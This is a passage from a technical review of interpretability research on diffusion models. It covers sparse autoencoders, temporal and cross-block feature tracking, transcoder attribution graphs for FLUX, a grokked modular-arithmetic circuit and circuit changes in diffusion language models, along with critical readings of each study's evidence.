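Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most. If two properties always occur together in those pictures, researchers can't tell from the pictures alone which one the feature represents. A feature that activates on the striped wings of certain birds could represent the presence of stripes, their density, their colour or the species. Tinaz and colleagues' outlines have the same weakness, because colour and texture can fill the same area.

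Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured how well different kinds of evidence help a language model predict what activates a feature. They studied two image encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, not diffusion models. For each of 1,000 features, they gave the language model some evidence about the feature and then asked it which of two new, similar pictures would activate the feature more. One kind of evidence came from intervention, in which they weakened or strengthened the feature and used a decoder to turn the altered activations back into a picture. The table gives accuracy for DINOv3 on bird photographs and on ImageNet; guessing would score 50 per cent on either.

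| Evidence about the feature | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Pictures with high activation | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| High activation and interventions | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| High and low activation | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| High and low activation and interventions | 74.8% | 76.2% |

When the language model was given only the pictures that activated a feature most, it was wrong about a third of the time on birds. Interventions helped there, but adding pictures with low activation helped more and took almost no effort. On ImageNet, where the differences between pictures are coarser, the interventions slightly lowered DINOv3's scores. The results don't carry over directly to diffusion models, but the ambiguity does, because it comes from the photographs and not from the type of network. *Revelio*, for instance, identifies its breed and layout features largely from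 the ten pictures that activate each feature most.

He and colleagues start from named attributes, so they don't have to name features afterwards. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the bottleneck of a face model, using timesteps from the noisier half of generation. Then they trained a linear map from the SAE's code to a shift in the bottleneck, with the same kind of CLIP loss as Kwon and colleagues. They treat the features with the largest weights in this map as the features for the attribute. To edit a picture, they strengthen only the top feature's part of the shift.

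They tested this by classifying faces from the selected features and by editing 32 faces per attribute. Their editing precision ratio is the average change in the target attribute, measured by a classifier, divided by the average change in other attributes. The last column gives the best result among five existing editing methods.

| Attribute | Accuracy from 1 feature | Accuracy from 16 features | Editing precision | Best other method |
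|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 67.1% | 99.3% | 4.47 | 3.36 |
| Big nose | 67.5% | 81.8% | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Young | 65.5% | 85.5% | 1.82 | 1.69 |
| Beard | 75.7% | 92.9% | 2.16 | 2.06 |
| Blond hair | 67.7% | 93.8% | 1.39 | 1.30 |

With two equally common classes, guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, so a single feature carries some, but far from all, of the information about its attribute. He et al. write that 16 features give more than 93 per cent accuracy for every attribute, but in their own results the accuracy for noses, youth and beards is no higher than 93 per cent.

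The smile edit is clearly more precise than those of the rival methods. For the other four attributes, the lead is smaller than the standard error of the method's own average, if the printed spreads are standard deviations over the 32 faces. A ratio near 1, as for noses, means that the edit changed the target about as much as the average unrelated attribute. Using more features at once improved smile classification but made the smile edit less precise. Some of the additional features probably respond to things that merely accompany a smile.

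The shift that He and colleagues add is a column of the linear map, which the CLIP loss trained to produce the attribute. It isn't the SAE feature's own vector. The feature determines how strongly the edit acts at each position, while the map determines what the edit does. A precise edit is therefore good evidence for the learned shift, but weaker evidence of what the SAE feature represents in the network.

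### Following a feature over time

Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each timestep, so feature 1722 at the first step is unrelated to feature 1722 halfway through. They matched features across time by comparing their labels. Training one SAE on complete histories avoids this matching, but the SAE then uses its features to describe what persists, because most of what a layer holds at one timestep is still there at the next.

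Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, remove the predictable part of the activations before training a sparse autoencoder. They recorded activations at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six timesteps, ten sampling steps apart, and fitted a linear map that predicts each set from the previous one. They then trained the autoencoder on the first set and the five prediction errors. For example, suppose an activation takes the values 10, 8, 11.4 and 9.12, and the linear map multiplies by 0.8. The errors are 0, 5 and 0, so something new entered at the second transition and then faded as predicted.

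The fit also bears on the dispute about whether timesteps have separate latent spaces. When each timestep's activations were scaled to the same spread, copying the previous activations forward explained 57 per cent of the variance at later timesteps. The linear map explained 67 per cent, leaving a third unexplained. The activations at different timesteps are therefore related but don't share one fixed space, which is consistent with Kwon and colleagues' averaged shift working over part of the process.

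In the new SAE, 64 per cent of features had at least three fifths of their effect at a single transition, compared with 4 per cent in an SAE trained on the raw histories. Much of this contrast depends on the measure, which counts only changes that the linear map does not predict. When Yeung and colleagues measured plain differences between timesteps, the figures were 59 per cent for the new SAE and 37 per cent for the other. The new SAE also reconstructs the raw activations less well, explaining 47 per cent of their variance compared with 58 per cent for the other.

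A better test introduces a change at a known time. For 290 pairs of prompts, such as one with a cat and one with a tiger, Yeung and colleagues started with the first prompt and switched to the second at one of four steps. They then used a linear classifier to tell from an SAE's features when the switch had happened. It was right 45 per cent of the time with the new SAE and 31 per cent with the raw SAE, where chance is 25 per cent. Because early switches change the picture more, they also ran the test with the overall size of the change removed. Accuracy rose to 54 per cent with the new SAE and fell to 27 per cent with the raw one. Separate SAEs for each timestep reached 63 per cent with all their features, because an active feature reveals which timestep it belongs to, but they can't follow one feature through time.

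Yeung and colleagues also applied their method to a diffusion transformer. Transformers have no bottleneck to edit, but an SAE can learn from the tokens of any block. Yeung and colleagues switched the class label at one of three steps, and their method identified the step correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for an SAE that shares one dictionary across timesteps. Interventions might be easier to interpret in a transformer, because no skip connections carry information around the edited tokens. Tinaz and colleagues expect to find similar features in transformers, because the training objective is the same. The label-switching test only partly supports this, because it shows when features change but not what they mean. Yeung and colleagues say the causal role of their features is still an open question.

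### Following a feature between blocks

Features may also move between layers during generation. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained a single SAE with 10,240 features on four attention blocks of SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, at all 50 sampling steps. One block is before the bottleneck, one is in it and two are after it. A small adapter for each block adjusts its activations before they enter the SAE. The SAE explained about 60 per cent of the variance. Four separate SAEs from earlier work explained 51 per cent with almost four times as many parameters, though Lei and Yao ran those on the single-step model they were designed for.

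With a single dictionary, they could follow the same feature through the network. They report that features for a concept are at first active mainly in the earliest of the four blocks, and that the activity moves to the bottleneck and the later blocks as the noise falls. An edit to one block could therefore miss the concept for part of the process, which may be one reason bottleneck edits lose their effect.

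However, the training procedure partly produces this pattern. One loss term pulls each block's average code towards the bottleneck's, which is part of the reason a feature has the same index in different blocks. Another component adds a learned offset to each feature that depends on the block and timestep, and this offset alone could shift activity from one block to another. Lei and Yao penalize the block-specific part of the offset to keep it small. Training an SAE without either component would help show how much of the pattern they produce.

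They also used the dictionary to remove concepts. For each concept and block, they picked the ten features that best separated prompts with the concept from matched prompts without it, and subtracted those features' vectors during generation. About seven of the ten features stayed the same when they changed the random seed. On 142 prompts that tend to produce nudity, an automatic detector flagged 59 of SDXL's original pictures and one after the edit. With the best earlier method in their comparison, it flagged 16.

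This is one of the largest effects anyone has obtained by changing SAE features in a diffusion model, but Lei and Yao subtract more than the features contribute. For the highest-ranked feature, they subtract on average five times its actual contribution, before applying a cap on the total change. Subtracting this much pushes the activations towards the opposite of the feature, which can prevent nudity even if the network normally draws it by other means. To test whether the network needs the feature to draw nudity, they would have to subtract exactly what it contributes.

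## Tracing the computation across layers and steps

Editing a feature doesn't reveal what normally activates it or which later features pass its effect on. Sparse autoencoders help little here, because they describe the activations at one point in the network but not the nonlinear transformation that follows. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapts a method used on language models to describe that transformation.

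### From layers to a graph of features

Their main model is FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image transformer with 57 blocks that generates a picture in four steps. In the first 19 blocks, text tokens and image tokens form two streams with separate weights, which exchange information only through attention. After the attention step, each stream passes through its own multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every token separately. Mazur and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of the 32 MLPs in the first 16 blocks. A transcoder is a wide network with few active features that receives the MLP's input x and predicts its output:

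features z = ReLU(Ex + b), predicted output = Dz + c.

An SAE has a similar formula but reconstructs its own input. In a transcoder, each row of E specifies what activates a feature, and each column of D specifies what the feature adds to the MLP's output. Each transcoder has 49,152 features, with an average of 23 to 605 active per token, depending on the layer and stream. The transcoder also receives the timestep, because the MLP's inputs change as the noise falls. Leaving out the timestep made little difference in the image stream. In the text stream, it roughly doubled the error at one layer and required about four times as many active features at another.

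Attention and normalization are also nonlinear, so the researchers run the network once for a given prompt and step, store the attention weights and normalization factors, and hold them fixed. They also add back each transcoder's error so that the modified network still gives the original output. The input to a later feature, before its ReLU, is then a constant plus a sum of contributions from earlier features, transcoder errors, and the text and image inputs. Each feature's contribution is its activation times a weight. For example, a text feature with activation 3 and weight 0.5 adds 1.5 to the input of an image feature for red, while another with activation 2 and weight −0.4 subtracts 0.8.

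Building an attribution graph means repeating this calculation for the earlier features, starting with the most influential. A program then merges copies of a feature at different positions and drops weak links. The median graph for an image feature has 310 nodes and about 16,000 links, and takes about 40 minutes to build. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one sampling step, so following the feature through generation requires a separate graph for each step.

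### When the text matters

Mazur and colleagues built graphs for 20 image features at all four steps. On average, the text stream supplied 90 per cent of the attribution at the first step and 5 per cent at the last. In FLUX.1[dev], a related model that takes 50 steps, the text stream's share fell from 78 to 6 per cent over the same noise levels. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it fell less, from 92 to 36 per cent. An intervention on FLUX.1[schnell] agreed with the graphs, since suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72 per cent of pictures, while doing so during the last two never removed it.

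The score gives a reason to expect this shift, although the researchers did not derive it that way. At pure noise, the prompt is the only evidence an ideal denoiser has about the picture. At low noise, most of what the prompt describes is already visible in the picture, so the prompt adds little, just as the class proportions in the two-point example stopped mattering once the class was clear. Any good text-to-image denoiser should therefore rely less on the prompt as the noise falls.

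The score doesn't determine which layers contribute most. For features in layer 12 at the last step, most image-stream links in the two FLUX models came from layers 0, 1 and 4 to 7. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, most came from layers 4 to 9, and almost none came from layers 0 and 1.

### Moving objects and changing style

Mazur and colleagues test a graph by multiplying a feature's activation by a chosen strength during generation. A strength of 0 would remove the feature, and a negative strength reverses its effect. In most experiments, human annotators judged the pictures without knowing which intervention had produced them.

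One experiment used prompts such as "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right". The text stream has features for "left" and "right", and the graph for the red image feature contains whichever of them the prompt attaches to the red object. Multiplying the "right" features by 10 and the "left" features by −10 put the red object in the right half of 85 per cent of the pictures. Multiplying only the "left" features by −10 did so in 39 per cent, and by −30 in 78 per cent. Swapping the two multipliers, which reinforces the existing layout, did not change 97.5 per cent of the pictures. The useful range is narrow, since changing both sets of features did almost nothing at strength 3 and ruined 59 of 80 pictures at strength 30.

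These results show that the text features can control placement, but they don't explain how information from the word "left" reaches the left side of the picture. The study found no clearly interpretable location features in the image stream, and its method holds the attention weights fixed. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, that carry information from relation words to image positions. One head carries most of this information for the first object in the prompt. It compares each image token's position code with the relation word, so the word affects the appropriate part of the grid even at the first step, when the image is pure noise. Later heads use the information this head adds to the image tokens to place the objects.

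The evidence on style is weaker because it consists of example pictures, with no blind ratings or success rate. The graph for a watercolour feature led back to five features, including ones for pastel colours, haze and steam. Strengthening or weakening all five together changed how much a picture of a cat looked like a watercolour, without changing the cat itself.

### Does the graph choose better features?

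The best comparison with single-feature steering concerns colour. When prompted for a white stop sign, FLUX.1[schnell] usually generates a red one. In the graph, text features on the words "stop sign" raise the red image feature, and those for "white" lower it. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature alone, then together with three text features chosen in different ways. The table gives the results for eight prompts with 30 pictures each.

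| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Red feature and the three that best separate the prompt from a neutral one | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Red feature and the three most often active with it | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
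| Red feature and three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The features from the graph clearly work better than the red feature alone. Their lead over features that are often active alongside the red feature is not statistically significant for the requested colour. They also destroyed fewer objects, and 30 of the roughly 33 they destroyed came from one prompt, for a blue strawberry. Three of the eight prompts came from an earlier test in which the same graph features succeeded almost every time, which may favour them.

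The graph's advantage was larger on the other two models. Among pictures that were red without intervention, it produced the requested colour in 82 per cent of cases on FLUX.1[dev], compared with 63 per cent for co-active features, and in 66 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with 41 per cent. A vision-language model labelled these pictures. On FLUX.1[schnell], its labels had shown a smaller difference in destroyed objects than the human annotator's.

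All the colour edits used a strength of −80, which subtracts 81 times what a feature normally contributes. As with the strong SAE edits, success at this strength is weak evidence of the features' normal role. As a control in another experiment, the researchers applied a strength of −30 to two features that the graph ranked as unimportant, and none of 85 pictures changed. The graph's ranking therefore has some predictive value, although the edits would also have had little effect if the features were barely active.

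In a more natural test, Mazur and colleagues removed exactly what a feature contributed at one position in the original network and measured the change in other features rather than in the picture. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.68 in graphs for image features and 0.55 in graphs for text features. This test compares only the sizes of the effects, not their directions.

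### What the graphs leave out

Earlier features account for 46 per cent of the quantity that the graph explains for image features, and 84 per cent for text features. For image features, another 30 per cent comes from transcoder errors and features that the program did not expand, 12 per cent comes from the text and image inputs, and the rest is lost when the program drops small contributions. The graphs cover only 16 of the 57 blocks, and they show what attention carried from one token to another but not why it connected those tokens.

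Some interventions did not work as intended. Pictures from prompts asking for five objects contained 5.3 on average, and amplifying the features for "five" raised this to 6.4. Amplifying the features for larger numbers always produced more objects, so these features affect quantity but do not set an exact count. For "a room without a cat", amplifying features for emptiness raised the share of pictures without a cat only from 8.75 to 12.5 per cent. The text stream represented the absence, but this had little effect on the image. The successful examples came from a search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so they are not a random sample of the network's computations.

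Mazur and colleagues did not use the score to find or check any of these mechanisms. Their graphs explain hidden features, not the network's output. The output of FLUX.1[schnell] may not approximate a score, because its developers trained it to finish in four steps. A graph that started from one component of the predicted velocity in an ordinary flow-matching model would show how features combine to produce part of the score. For the FLUX models, this would require transcoders for the remaining blocks too.

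### A network that learned to add

If researchers know an algorithm that solves a task, they can check whether a network has learned it. Joon Hyeok Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained diffusion transformers to add numbers shown as pictures of letters. The letters A to W stand for 0 to 22, and sums start again from zero after 22. Given U (20) and F (5), a network should draw C (2), because 20 + 5 − 23 = 2. The researchers trained the networks on 90 per cent of the possible pairs and tested them on the rest.

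In the simplest version, each letter always has the same picture, and the network has a single block. The ideal denoiser is then known exactly, and it returns the picture of the correct sum at every noise level, but this doesn't specify how to compute the sum. A network that memorized the answers and one that performed the addition could output the same score on every training pair, so distinguishing them requires testing on held-out pairs. The network first learned the training pairs while its accuracy on held-out pairs stayed near chance. Much later, that accuracy rose sharply to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

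Kim and colleagues found numbers arranged on circles inside the trained network. On the simplest circle, the number x lies x/23 of the way round. Turning by 20/23 and then by 5/23 leads to the same point as turning by 2/23, so adding angles gives the correct sum modulo 23. The network also uses three other circles, on which each step is 3, 7 or 9 times as large. Neighbouring numbers are close together on the first circle, with a cosine of 0.96 for the angle between them. Averaged over all four circles, this cosine is 0.13, which makes the correct answer easier to tell from its neighbours.

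If A and B are the angles of the two numbers, the network can combine them using the identity

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

This requires multiplication, which attention provides by multiplying value vectors by attention weights. Both contain sines and cosines of the individual numbers. At the input to the MLP's nonlinearity, these terms have largely disappeared and products of them dominate. The researchers then looked along a direction associated with the cosine of the sum on the first circle, and the activations there closely followed

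138,910 cos A cos B − 139,849 sin A sin B.

The two coefficients are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as the identity requires. Across the four circles, formulas of this kind explained 87 to 96 per cent of the variance, while formulas for other frequencies explained at most 1 per cent.

This is a much more complete account than any graph of FLUX provides, but the evidence for the circuit is correlational. The paper uses "ablation studies" to mean changes to the task, the training or the network, such as using Japanese characters, numbers up to 46 or two blocks. The circles also appeared for other ranges of numbers and for Japanese characters. No experiment tested whether removing the four frequencies from the activations reduced accuracy to chance while removing other frequencies did no harm.

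The circles also come from networks that had already generalized. The paper reports no matching measurements from the memorizing stage, so it doesn't show when the circles formed. A harder version, with 256 pictures of each letter, gives a partial comparison. The one-block network failed to generalize, even when widened, and its attention layer received activations that mixed different letters together. Adding an MLP before attention separated the letters into clearer clusters, and the network then reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs.

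### When the network stops correcting mistakes

In this harder version, generation took 50 steps. Kim and colleagues replaced the half-made picture with an equally noisy picture of a wrong letter and let sampling continue. The network could correct some of these mistakes early in generation, but none from step 20 on. Over the same period, the activations spread more evenly across frequencies. The step at which this spreading accelerated the most predicted when correction would fail, with an R² of 0.84 across several ranges of numbers and two sets of characters. The researchers conclude that the network moves from arithmetic to visual refinement.

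They did not compare this behaviour with the exact score, which would keep correcting the letter at every noise level. For any two given numbers, the possible clean pictures all show the correct sum. An ideal denoiser averages only those pictures, however clearly the noisy input shows another letter. The failure is therefore an error in the learned field, and it occurs on inputs that training almost never produces. At low noise, the correct letter is already visible in ordinary training inputs, so training does not penalize a network that only sharpens the visible letter.

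Another experiment used points on a circle instead of pictures and compared networks that predicted clean data, velocity or noise. These networks stopped correcting mistakes at steps 33, 36 and 34, respectively, but the signal measured in their hidden layers predicted steps 39, 1 and 3. The signal varied widely even though the three outputs are interchangeable and the networks behaved similarly. A signal found in one type of diffusion model may therefore fail in another that estimates the same score.

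The modular task shows that training a denoiser can produce a recognizable algorithm, but large image models rarely face problems with one correct answer and a known method. The timing result may apply better to those models. In a U-Net trained on CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues used the separation between classes in the activations to predict when the network would stop correcting a picture of the wrong class. Their predictions were off by no more than 6 per cent of the sampling path at all seven places they measured. The result doesn't identify the circuit that makes the correction.

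### Language models that learned to fill blanks

Some diffusion language models start as autoregressive models, which predict each word from the words before it, and are then trained further to fill blanks using text on both sides. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two such models, Dream and DiffuLLaMA, with the models they came from, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2. All four have about 7 billion parameters, far more than in the modular test, but the tasks are still artificial.

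For each task, the researchers changed a decisive detail in the prompt and estimated how much each connection between attention heads and MLPs contributed to the change in the output. They kept the 1,000 strongest connections in each model. In the table, overlap is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either set. The layer values are averages weighted by contribution, before and after diffusion training.

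| Task | Overlap, Qwen and Dream | Average layer | Overlap, LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name who received an object | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Give a later year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reach a target number by arithmetic | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Fill in a missing phrase | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

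Dream and Qwen share about 320 of their 1,000 connections on the name task, but only about 16 on the arithmetic task. Kong and colleagues conclude that diffusion training keeps old circuits for tasks that need only the preceding text and reorganizes them for tasks that depend on the whole sequence. The arithmetic results support this in both pairs. The phrase results are less clear, because Dream overlaps with Qwen more on that task than on the name task. Dream's average layer on the phrase task was also 3.8 in the main experiment, which used three denoising steps, but about 10.6 in a check with two or four steps. This difference makes the shift for phrases smaller than the one for years, and the paper does not explain it.

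Removing the shared connections on the name task cut accuracy to 28 per cent, while removing the same number of unshared ones left it at 92 per cent. The shared connections matter, but this may be because they are the strongest ones. On the arithmetic task, removing selected parts of layers 2 to 8 from the diffusion model lowered accuracy from 91 to 35 per cent, while accuracy in the controls was 89 per cent. The paper reports no matching test on the original model, so this result doesn't show that those layers became more important during diffusion training. The paper also stresses that the 1,000 connections are not complete circuits. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), which studies how masked diffusion models learn from examples in their prompts, describes this kind of research as still emerging.

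The discrete counterpart of the score depends on each hidden word's probability given the visible words, which helps explain why the tasks could differ. In the name task, the blank comes last, so the autoregressive model already had to predict the same probability. In the phrase task, the ideal output changes because it also depends on the words after the blank. Kong and colleagues used a similar idea to group their tasks, measuring whether later text made a diffusion model less uncertain about a word, but they did not use it to find the circuits. The circuit can change even when the ideal output stays the same. On the name task, DiffuLLaMA shares only about 160 of its 1,000 strongest connections with LLaMA.
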